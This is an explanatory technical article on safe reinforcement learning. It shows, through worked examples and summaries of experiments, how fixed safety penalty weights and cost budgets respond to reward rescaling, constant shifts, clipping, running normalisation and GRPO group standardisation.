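# How safety penalty weights depend on reward scale and task

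## Penalty weights, cost budgets and the link between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing its task. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

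Training an agent to maximise reward does not discourage unsafe behaviour that the reward leaves out. Designers therefore often record a second number, the cost, for unsafe events such as collisions or for quantities such as the torque in a robot's motors. They can multiply the cost by a fixed number, the penalty weight, and subtract the result from the reward. Alternatively, they can set a cost budget, a limit that the expected cost must not exceed, and have the training algorithm find the best policy within it. The two approaches can produce identical behaviour on a single task but different behaviour when the rewards change size, the algorithm normalises them differently or the agent moves to another task.

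OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

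### The two formulations

Let J_R stand for the expected return of a policy and J_C for its expected total cost. With a penalty weight λ, the problem is:

maximise J_R − λJ_C, where λ ≥ 0 stays fixed throughout training.

This is still an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The designer can replace each step's reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost of that step, and run any standard algorithm. Many familiar reward functions already have this form. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that is rewarded for moving forward and staying alive, and penalized for energy use and for the impact of its feet on the floor. Each signal has its own coefficient.

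With a cost budget d, the problem is:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

The usual mathematical model for this second problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a CMDP as having several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what the policy may do. Both J_R and J_C are usually sums in which later steps count for less, though some papers use plain totals or averages per step. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety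 requirements. Recent papers such as *SHAPO* (2026), on safe exploration, still use the same definition.

### A delivery robot with three routes

For example, a delivery robot can reach its destination by three routes, which differ in reward and in how many times the robot touches a hazard.

| Route | Reward | Hazard contacts | Score with weight λ | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4λ | 6 |
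| Middle | 8 | 1 | 8 − λ | 7 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the designer wants the middle route. It scores higher than the fast route when 8 − λ > 10 − 4λ, which means λ > 2/3, and higher than the slow route when 8 − λ > 5, which means λ < 3. The robot therefore takes the middle route for any weight between 2/3 and 3. It takes the fast route, with its four contacts, if the weight is lower, and the slow route if the weight is higher. From here on, the tuned weight is λ = 1, which the designer chose after some trial runs.

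A budget of one contact gives the same result, because the fast route exceeds it and the middle route has the higher reward of the remaining two.

A policy can also choose among the routes at random. If the robot takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips and the slow route on the rest, its expected cost is 1, which meets the budget, but its expected return is only 6.25. The middle route, with a return of 8, is still the best choice.

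Under that mixture, one trip in four involves four contacts, but the policy still complies because the budget applies only to the expected cost. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises this problem for agents that must stay within budget on each request. Ray and colleagues list several stricter versions that researchers have studied, including a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level and a limit that applies separately in every state. The expected-cost budget remains the common one and is used here.

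### The multiplier as a slope

The weight and the budget are linked by the curve that plots the best expected return any policy can achieve against the budget. For the delivery robot, the curve starts at 5 when the budget is zero, because only the slow route is allowed. Between budgets of 0 and 1, the best policy mixes the slow and middle routes, and each extra contact allowed raises the expected return by 3. Between 1 and 4, it mixes the middle and fast routes, and each extra contact adds only 2/3. Above 4, the curve is flat at 10 because the robot already takes the fast route every time.

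The slope of this curve is the budget's Lagrange multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that a constraint's multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable value changes with the constraint's limit, wherever that change is smooth. Economists call this a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on systems that answer questions by searching a graph of facts, uses multipliers in this way. Its multiplier for text length measures the gain in accuracy from allowing one more token (a word or piece of a word).

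The robot's curve has a corner at a budget of exactly 1, where the slope is 3 on the left and 2/3 on the right. Every value in between is a valid multiplier, which is why the range of weights that give the middle route has the same two endpoints. Boyd and Vandenberghe cover corners with an inequality that holds over the whole curve. In terms of return and budget, a straight line through the current point, with the multiplier as its slope, never falls below the curve. With λ = 1, the line through a return of 8 at budget 1 reaches 7 at budget 0 and 11 at budget 4, above the best returns of 5 and 10. A line with a slope of 1/2 would reach only 9.5 at budget 4, below the fast route's return of 10, so a weight of 1/2 is too small to keep the robot on the middle route.

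The slope also gives the units of the weight λ, which are reward per contact, whereas the budget d is a number of contacts. With λ = 1, the robot will accept one more contact whenever it brings more than one unit of reward. A designer can judge whether one contact per trip is acceptable without knowing anything about the reward function, but must know what a unit of reward represents in the task to judge whether λ = 1 is sensible. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about deep learning in general: a coefficient sets only a trade-off, whereas a constraint level specifies the outcome, in the units of the quantity it limits. The same point underlies Tessler and colleagues' claim that their budget-based algorithm is "reward agnostic", meaning unaffected by the scale of the reward.

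Converting a budget into a weight requires knowing the curve, or at least its slope near the budget. With three known routes, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a realistic task, nobody knows the curve before training, and finding one point on it means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Ray and colleagues therefore object that there is no invertible map from a safety specification to the correct trade-off parameter, at least none that a designer could check before running the algorithm. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that varying the weight gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the budget, but they also call the relationship between the two "not trivial".

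### Where a fixed weight falls short of a budget

The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses the fact that, given the best policies for any two budgets, some policy achieves the average of their returns at the average of their costs. The best return at the halfway budget is therefore at least that average return, so the curve of best return against budget is concave, meaning its slope never increases as the budget grows. If rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under budget, there is a best weight λ* at which the penalised problem (with the constant λ*d added back) has the same optimal value as the constrained one. For neural-network policies the two values match only approximately, and the error shrinks as the network becomes able to represent more policies.

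Equal values do not guarantee the same policy, however. If the robot's budget rises from 1 to 2, the best policy takes the middle route on two trips out of three and the fast route on the third, for an expected cost of 2 and an expected return of about 8.67. The slope at this budget is 2/3, so λ* = 2/3. At that weight, the fast and middle routes have the same score, 22/3, and so does every mixture of them. An agent trained with the weight fixed at 2/3 may therefore take the fast route every time, at double the budget, and still get the highest possible score.

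Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen in an ordinary task. Their agent moves between a base and two regions that it must monitor. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. No fixed weights single out this policy. If being in either region earns the same reward as being at the base, all policies earn the same reward, including one that never leaves the first region.

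The need for randomness is limited. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomises in no more states than there are constraints. With a single budget, that policy randomises in at most one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted sums.

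The gap between weights and budgets widens if mixing is not available. Suppose the middle route paid 6 instead of 8 and the robot had to commit to one route. A budget of 1 would still give the middle route, but no weight would, because the weight would have to be above 4/3 for the middle route to beat the fast one and below 1 for it to beat the slow one. Ramirez and colleagues give a cleaner mathematical version, in which the task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is inside the interval, where sin x equals the limit. Adding c times sin x to the objective always puts the minimum at one of the two ends, where the constraint either fails or holds with more room than necessary. Their argument concerns deep learning problems such as making a network sparse. In reinforcement learning, random policies remove this obstacle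 but leave the problem of ties.

### Letting an algorithm find the weight

The standard way to enforce a budget is to let the penalty weight move during training. The starting point is the Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d), which is the penalised objective with the constant λd added. For any given λ the constant makes no difference to which policy is best. A Lagrangian method alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and changing the multiplier according to the rule:

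λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is a small positive step size that the designer chooses. When the expected cost exceeds the budget, the multiplier rises in proportion to the excess, which increases the penalty on unsafe behaviour. When the expected cost is under budget, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. In the version that Tessler and colleagues analyse, the policy updates faster than the multiplier, so it can adapt to each new multiplier value before that value changes again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty coefficient that adds up past violations of the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty weight is the special case in which η is zero.

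For the delivery robot, assume that d = 1, η = 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the robot finds the best route for each multiplier before the next update. At λ = 0 it takes the fast route, which has four contacts, three over budget, so the multiplier rises to 0.3. The fast route still scores best at 0.3 and 0.6, so two more updates raise the multiplier to 0.9. The middle route then scores best, its expected cost equals the budget, and the multiplier stops changing. The updates reach a value in the range from 2/3 to 3 without anyone having to calculate that range beforehand.

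With a budget of 2, the multiplier never settles. It climbs to 0.6, where the robot still takes the fast route, then jumps to 0.8. There the robot switches to the middle route, which is under budget, so the multiplier drops to 0.7 and then back to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle the robot takes the fast route once and the middle route twice, which is the best mixture for this budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent keeps acting while the multiplier keeps updating, its long-run average cost meets the budget, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The guarantee doesn't hold if the process is stopped and the current policy kept, because the robot would then take only the fast route or only the middle one.

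For the original routes, λ = 1 and d = 1 lead to the same behaviour. The next step is to see what happens to each when something else changes.

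## What happens when the reward or the cost is rescaled

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward in a task by the same positive number a. Each policy's expected return becomes aJ_R, and the policy with the highest J_R still has the highest aJ_R. For an agent that cares only about reward, the best policy is the same as before. With a penalty weight, the objective becomes:

aJ_R − λJ_C = a(J_R − (λ/a)J_C).

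The a outside the brackets multiplies every policy's score equally, so it doesn't change their order. This leaves the original problem with a weight of λ/a. Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty weight by 10. To keep the original ranking, the designer must multiply λ by a as well. Stooke and colleagues likewise state that if two tasks' rewards differ only by a constant factor, the tasks have the same best policy, but their best weights λ* differ by that factor.

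If every cost is multiplied by b, the penalty becomes λbJ_C, and the designer must divide the weight by b to keep the same trade-off between reward and cost. For example, measuring torque in millinewton-metres instead of newton-metres makes each cost 1,000 times larger, so the weight must be divided by 1,000. If rewards are also multiplied by a, the new weight is λa/b, so equal factors cancel. A cost budget must also be converted when the cost units change.

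All this assumes that the objective contains only reward and cost. Many algorithms also add an entropy bonus, which rewards acting randomly and is weighted by a fixed coefficient called the temperature. If the rewards grow tenfold and the temperature stays the same, the bonus's weight relative to the rewards falls to a tenth and the best policy becomes less random, even in a task with no costs. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes how a high enough temperature similarly outweighs any fixed safety penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. To keep the same balance, a designer who multiplies the rewards by *a* must therefore multiply both λ and the temperature by *a*.

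### The delivery robot with larger and smaller rewards

The table gives each route's score at the tuned weight of λ = 1, first with all rewards divided by 10, then with the original rewards, then with all rewards multiplied by 10.

| | Rewards × 0.1 | Original rewards | Rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route (4 contacts) | −3 | 6 | 96 |
| Middle route (1 contact) | −0.2 | 7 | 79 |
| Slow route (0 contacts) | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
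| Best route at λ = 1 | Slow | Middle | Fast |
| Weights that give the middle route | 0.067 to 0.3 | 0.67 to 3 | 6.67 to 30 |

With rewards ten times larger, the robot takes the fast route and touches a hazard four times per trip instead of once. The middle route now beats the fast one only when 80 − λ > 100 − 4λ (λ > 6.67), and beats the slow one when 80 − λ > 50 (λ < 30). With rewards ten times smaller, the penalty for a single contact exceeds the middle route's entire reward, and the robot takes the slow route. With a budget of one contact, the robot takes the middle route in all three columns.

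Smaller changes can also affect the route. At λ = 1, the robot keeps to the middle route only while a is between 1/3 and 1.5, so increasing the rewards by just over 50% makes it take the fast route. With a weight of about 1.41, it would keep to the middle route even if the rewards were multiplied or divided by 2.1. No weight allows a larger factor in both directions, because rescaling moves both ends of the workable range together, and the top is only 4.5 times the bottom.

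### Why behaviour jumps at certain weights

Each route's score falls linearly as λ increases, at a rate equal to the route's number of contacts. The best route changes only where the two highest-scoring routes tie, which happens at λ = 2/3 and λ = 3 for the original rewards. Between these two values, changing λ doesn't change the robot's behaviour. When the rewards are larger, the ties occur at higher values of λ, so a fixed λ that was above one of them can end up below it.

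Randomly mixing routes does not smooth out these jumps. A mixture of the fast and middle routes is optimal only at λ = 2/3, where the two tie, and rescaling the reward or the cost even slightly makes one of them better.

The more sharply the trade-off curve bends at the desired point, the more error in λ a designer can tolerate. If the middle route earned a reward of 6.3 instead of 8, it would lie just above the straight line between the slow and fast routes, which has a height of 6.25 at one contact. The workable range of λ would shrink to between 1.23 and 1.30. With a weight of 1.27, a 3% rise in the rewards would then make the fast route optimal, and a 2.5% fall would make the slow one optimal. Where the curve is perfectly straight, every point is optimal at the same weight, so the designer cannot use the weight to choose among them.

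The cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues is more extreme. Because its trade-off curve is not convex, the solution jumps from one end of the interval to the other as the penalty coefficient passes 1. Multiplying the objective by ten would move the jump to 10.

*TherapyGym* (2026) is a practical example of a narrow workable range. Its reward for a therapy chatbot adds scores for nine counselling skills, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and subtracts a weighted penalty for safety violations. Of the four weights tried, only 0.1 worked well. With no penalty, the violation rate rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early in training and destabilised learning. These higher weights failed because they disrupted training, not because they changed which policy was best, but a designer would still have to avoid them.

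### Sweeping the cost factor in six Doom tasks

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, measured how behaviour changes with the penalty weight in six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agent sees first-person images and, depending on the task, collects items, shoots targets or climbs down a cave. It incurs costs for events such as lava burns, falls and harm to neutral characters. Each agent was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the reward minus 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 times the cost. The benchmark's standard protocol trains each agent for 500 million steps and uses five random seeds. The table shows the cost per episode on the easiest level of each task.

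| Task | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.09 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 92.23 | 19.13 | 6.00 | 2.12 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.49 | 23.06 | 6.03 | 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage | 41.34 | 33.23 | 24.60 | 8.55 |
| Precipice Plunge | 408.35 | 399.14 | 2.29 | 1.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 13.25 | 10.28 | 6.37 | 0.20 |

Halving the factor has the same effect on the best policy as doubling every reward, so the table also indicates the effect of rescaling the reward. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at enemies that move among neutral characters, the cost changes fairly gradually with the factor. In Precipice Plunge, the cost hardly changes between factors of 0.1 and 0.5, then falls from 399.14 to 2.29 between 0.5 and 1.

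In that task the agent must reach the bottom of a cave. It can leap, which is quick but causes heavy fall damage, or carefully descend a winding staircase. In the benchmark's main comparison, an agent with no penalty earned a reward of 243.42 at a cost of 475.62. Subtracting the cost times the penalty factor from the reward gives that behaviour a score of about 5.6 at a factor of 0.5 and about −232 at a factor of 1. This may explain why the agent stopped leaping somewhere between the two factors. Leaping still isn't the best policy at 0.5, since the staircase leads to the same depth without the damage, but the agent may have had too little incentive to learn the harder descent.

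The rewards in this sweep are harder to interpret than the costs. At a factor of 0.1, the agent earns more reward in all six tasks than the agent with no penalty does in the main comparison, and adding a penalty should not by itself raise reward. For the main experiments, Tomilin and colleagues chose a factor of 1, which they describe as giving reward and cost equal weight. But a unit of cost is one point of the agent's health in Precipice Plunge and one dead neutral character in Collateral Damage, so the same factor sets a different trade-off in each task.

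### A smaller cost and a squared penalty

Some methods penalise the square of the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget, multiplied by a fixed parameter β, instead of the cost itself. The penalty is zero when the policy is within budget. This means β needs less precise tuning, but the right value still depends on scale.

If the delivery robot with a budget of one contact takes the fast route on a fraction p of trips and the middle route on the rest, its expected return is 8 + 2p and its expected cost is 3p over budget. The score 8 + 2p − 9βp² is highest at p = 1/(9β), provided β is at least 1/9, which leaves the robot 1/(3β) contacts over budget. With β = 10, the excess is 0.033 contacts per trip. If the rewards are ten times larger, the excess becomes 0.33, and β must rise to 100 to return it to 0.033. A tenfold change in the cost units changes the penalty a hundredfold, because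 the penalty squares the excess cost. No finite β removes the excess. *CSPO* (2026) gives the general result that squared penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient grows without limit.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, tested a penalty of this kind in a small grid world with four holes. The agent tries to spread its time as evenly as possible over all states and actions, with no ordinary reward, while keeping its average cost at or below zero. A hole costs 50 and every other square costs −0.001. The first experiment used values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. The second cut the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 and used values of β about 25 times larger, from 0.013 to 0.25. Each setting ran with ten random seeds. With the smaller cost, the method needed a larger β to get similar results,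 and Wolf and colleagues conclude that β should depend on the relative sizes of the objective and the constraint.

The result supports the direction of the scaling rule but not its exact form. Under a squared penalty, dividing every cost by 25 would require a β 625 times larger, but the experiment changed only the cost of the holes, which also changed the constraint. The agent can spend about one step in 50,000 in a hole and still meet the limit when the hole cost is 50, compared with about one in 2,000 when it is 2.

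In the same study's grid world with the original costs, once the squared penalty's β was large enough for the agent to meet the constraint, raising it by several orders of magnitude left the final behaviour almost unchanged. Training took longer, though, converging after about 2,200 epochs (rounds of training) at β = 0.005 and about 10,000 at β = 100. For a designer who is unsure of the scale, setting β too high therefore mostly lengthens training, whereas setting an ordinary penalty weight too high sends the delivery robot down the slow route.

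### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers sometimes add a constant k to the reward at every step, for instance to make all rewards positive. If every episode lasts T steps, this raises each policy's total return by kT, so the ranking of policies stays the same at any penalty weight. The ranking also stays the same in tasks that never end and discount later rewards, because every policy gains the same discounted sum. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) confirms in a toy example that a constant shift leaves the best policy unchanged, although it can affect how fast the agent finds that policy.

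Adding a constant to the reward of every step favours some policies over others when the agent's behaviour affects the length of the episode. Suppose the fast, middle and slow routes take 10, 14 and 20 steps. Adding 0.5 per step brings all three returns to 15, so the robot takes the slow route at any positive penalty weight. Subtracting 0.5 per step brings the returns to 5, 1 and −5. At λ = 1 the robot then takes the fast route, because its score is 1 and the middle route's is 0. A weight between 1.33 and 6 would restore the middle route. No weight would do so in the first case, so retuning λ cannot always undo the effect of an additive constant.

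Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, found a strong effect of this kind in a recommendation system. The system suggests up to ten items in sequence to lead a user gradually towards a target item, and it chooses when to stop. Each extra item earned a positive reward on average, and within a few hundred training updates the system produced paths of the maximum length that were nearly identical for all users. In a test on Amazon book data, the researchers divided each step's reward by its standard deviation, then subtracted a constant between 0 and 1. With constants near 0, paths grew to about ten items. At 0.6 the length was unstable, at 0.8 it collapsed to about one item, and at 1.0 the paths were nearly empty. Subtracting the average reward measured in the first epoch gave stable paths of three or four items. Hou and colleagues accept that the best policy might well use long paths,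 but they object that lengthening paths is so easy that the system never learns to choose good items.

Similar problems appear in imitation learning, where the agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose rewards were always positive ran every episode to the time limit and failed the task in all environments. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but in a task that could also end in other ways, they led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate.

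A safety penalty can make rewards negative. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and the penalty for motor torque outweighs the reward for moving, falling over immediately may give the best score. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns about combining negative rewards with early termination. It suggests a penalty for ending the episode or an "alive bonus", a positive constant for each step before the end. The right size for this bonus also depends on the reward scale, because it has to be large enough to offset the typical penalty but not so large that the agent learns to stand still.

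### Can the designer just rescale the weight?

If the designer knows that every reward has grown by a constant factor a, either multiplying λ by a or dividing the rewards by a restores the original trade-off between reward and cost. A switch from dollars to cents therefore requires no new training runs to find the weight, and it is no reason to prefer a cost budget to a penalty.

The rescaling factor is often unknown. For example, a reward function learned from people's preferences may have no natural scale or zero point. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned values doesn't change how well they fit the preference data, but can change which policies are best when episodes vary in length. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies the same problem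 with several objectives, where transformations that cannot be detected from preference data change the weights needed for a given trade-off.

If the rescaling factor is unknown, the designer has to search for a workable weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment and looked for the largest weight up to which the return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. In CarGoal, a navigation task, no weight met this threshold, so the experiment used 0.3, which came closest. Neighbouring weights in that sweep differ by a factor of about three. A grid with that spacing would find a workable weight for the delivery robot's original rewards, but it would skip the range from 1.23 to 1.30 in the version with the nearly straight curve.

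A correct weight can become wrong if the scale of the reward or cost drifts during training. Stooke and colleagues note that the relative sizes of reward and cost can change considerably while an agent is learning a single task. The designer would then have to keep correcting λ during training, by a factor that also keeps changing. Software that normalises rewards during training can cause this drift even when the task's own rewards stay the same.

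## How a penalty weight's effect changes during training

Most training software alters the rewards before using them to update the policy, for example by capping them or dividing them by a measure of their spread. The effective weight is the cost's relative influence on an update after this processing. Dividing every reward and penalty by the same number doesn't change the effective weight, but many common methods process them differently.

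### Clipping

DeepMind's early agents for Atari video games clipped rewards, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which let one set of training parameters work for games with very different scores. Suppose a robot trained with the same clipping earns 1 for each metre it travels and loses 100 for each collision. The designer wants a collision to cancel 100 metres of progress, but clipping changes the penalty to −1, so a collision cancels only one metre, even if the designer raises the penalty to 1,000.

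Clipping can also remove the differences in reward that the penalty is meant to be weighed against. If the delivery robot receives its whole reward on arrival, clipping reduces the rewards for the fast, middle and slow routes from 10, 8 and 5 to 1 each. With a penalty of one point per hazard contact, the routes then score −3, 0 and 1. The slow route scores highest at any positive weight, because routes with more contacts no longer earn more reward.

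When a reward and a penalty occur on the same step, the software clips their sum. A reward of 5 minus a penalty of 2 leaves 3, which the software clips to 1, the same amount the agent would have received without the violation.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Other software divides each reward by a running standard deviation s, an estimate of how widely recent rewards or returns have varied. As the agent learns to earn more reward, s often grows. The effect on the penalty depends on whether the penalty is applied before or after the division.

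If the software subtracts the penalty before scaling, it divides both parts by the same number, giving (r − λc)/s = r/s − λc/s, so the ratio of reward to penalty does not depend on s. However, if the algorithm also uses an entropy bonus, a large λ makes the penalised rewards vary more, which raises s and shrinks the task reward relative to the bonus.

If the software divides only the task reward by s and subtracts the penalty afterwards, the penalty's weight in the original units is λs, which changes whenever s does. At λ = 1, the delivery robot takes the middle route only while s is between 2/3 and 3. With s = 0.5 early in training, it would take the fast route, and with s = 4 later, it would take the slow one. Designers can easily make this mistake when the environment reports the cost separately and the normalisation code handles only the reward. Some may do it deliberately so that the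 penalty's weight grows as rewards rise, but a λ tuned at one value of s may fail at another.

### Scoring responses against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, divides scores by a different number for each prompt. The model generates a group of responses to the prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. To calculate a response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from the response's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

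Suppose each correct response earns 1 and each safety violation costs λ. The model gives four correct responses to a prompt, one of which contains a violation, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The mean is 1 − λ/4. The three compliant responses are λ/4 above it, and the violating response is 3λ/4 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.433λ. Dividing by it gives advantages of 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 and −1.732, whether λ is 0.01 or 1, because λ cancels. (Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. This changes the numbers slightly, but λ still cancels.)

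λ does matter on another prompt, where two responses are correct and two are wrong, with one violation in each pair. The task rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the costs are 0, 1, 0 and 1.

| Response | Advantage at λ = 0.01 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no violation | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Correct, violation | 0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong, no violation | −0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong, violation | −1.01 | −1.41 |

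At λ = 0.01, a violation lowers a response's advantage by 0.02 in the mixed group and by 2.31 in the all-correct group, so the same weight has more than 100 times the effect on the second prompt that it has on the first. GRPO divides reward and penalty by the same number within each group, which keeps their ratio, but a policy update combines many groups with different divisors. When all responses in a group earn the same task reward, the divisor is tiny, and even a small penalty produces advantages as large as those from task reward in other groups.

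The penalty's effect also depends on group size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of a group in which k of G responses score 1 and the rest score 0 as √(k(G−k))/G. A single violation among otherwise equal responses therefore has an advantage of −√(G−1), which is −1.73 in a group of 4 and −3.87 in a group of 16. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge advantages nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Increasing the group size to stabilize updates may therefore also strengthen the penalty for rare violations.

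Costs that measure severity lose information in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward for an item is the share of people who named it. In the worst case, when nothing else in the group scores, an item that one person in 40 named gets the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. A violation of severity 1/40 could likewise count as much as one of severity 1. One training run with these fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but a run with a different model and a control on response length trained normally.

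### A formula for the effective weight

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a formula for this effect. For one group, let R be the task reward, C the cost and S = R − λC the penalised score, with standard deviations σ_R, σ_C and σ_S. Let Z_R and Z_C be the standardised reward and cost, meaning each with its own mean subtracted and divided by its own standard deviation. A response's distance from the mean score is then σ_R Z_R − λσ_C Z_C. Dividing by σ_S gives its advantage:

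A = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C.

The effective weight of the standardised cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S. In the all-correct group, the task reward doesn't vary, so σ_S equals λσ_C and the effective weight is 1 for any λ. In the mixed group, the effective weight is about 0.01 when λ = 0.01.

Under the formula, the penalty can strengthen as a model improves. Suppose every prompt in a batch resembles either the all-correct group or the mixed group, and λ = 0.01. If one prompt in ten is all-correct, the average effective weight is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. When the model improves so that nine in ten are all-correct, the average rises to about 0.90, roughly eight times as high. Reducing λ to 0.001 would barely lower it. This example assumes that violations remain equally common, because groups in which no response or every response contains a violation have no variation in cost and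 add nothing to the penalty's effect.

The divisor σ_S also depends on whether reward and cost rise together:

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λCov(R, C).

Cov(R, C) is the covariance, which is positive when responses with higher rewards also tend to have higher costs. Suppose both correct responses contain violations and neither wrong response does, so that rewards and costs are both 1, 1, 0 and 0. At λ = 0.9, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. At λ = 1.1, the first two scores become −0.1, and every advantage changes sign. The preference should reverse when λ passes 1, but the scores differ by only 0.1 in both cases, and the division turns that small difference into a large one. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that opposing reward components can shrink the shared divisor in this way and amplify noise.

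When there are several costs, they share a divisor, so changing one cost's weight also changes the influence of the reward and of every other cost. Girgis and colleagues prove this and show that the size of the change depends on how the reward and costs vary together. Raising the weight on collisions may therefore weaken the penalty for speeding, even if the weight on speeding stays the same.

### What happened in experiments

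Girgis and colleagues tested this in a 10 × 10 grid. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the squares are lava, and each visit to one incurs a cost of 1. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at each step, and the agent also incurs a cost whenever the charge is below 10%. It can recharge by staying in place. The agent trains on groups of eight episodes.

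In one set of runs, the researchers fixed the lava weight at nine values between 0 and 1. When GRPO standardised the penalised score as a whole (joint standardisation), a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum, so larger weights changed little. This is probably because an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal, so all eight episodes often get no reward and lava accounts for most of the difference between them. When the researchers standardised reward and costs separately, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. Adding a battery penalty with a weight of 0.1 increased these agents' lava visits at lava weights up to 0.5, but made no visible difference under joint standardisation.

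In another set of runs, an algorithm adjusted the multipliers to keep the lava and battery rates below 1%. Under joint standardisation, both rates dropped to almost zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and fluctuated more, and the size order of the goal and lava weights reversed about 150,000 steps into training. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the limits, and results varied less across five random seeds. When the researchers relaxed the battery limit to 10%, agents trained with joint standardisation still kept both rates near zero at first, and they reached the goal less often.

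In the grid, joint standardisation made agents more cautious than the designer asked. The error can also go the other way. In the same paper's driving experiment, one safety measure stayed below its target even though the multiplier was nearly at its maximum. The direction of the error depends on whether the reward or the cost varies more within a group.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from language models, though its penalty concerns the length of correct answers, not safety. With ordinary GRPO, a model averaged 5,788 tokens per answer on a set of 500 maths problems. A length penalty with a weight of 0.01 cut this to 1,349, and a weight 20 times larger, 0.2, cut it by only another 6%, to 1,265. Accuracy, however, fell from 87.2% without the penalty to 76.0% at the lower weight and 60.5% at the higher one. On a harder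 set of problems, the two weights gave almost the same accuracy, and the higher weight produced slightly longer answers.

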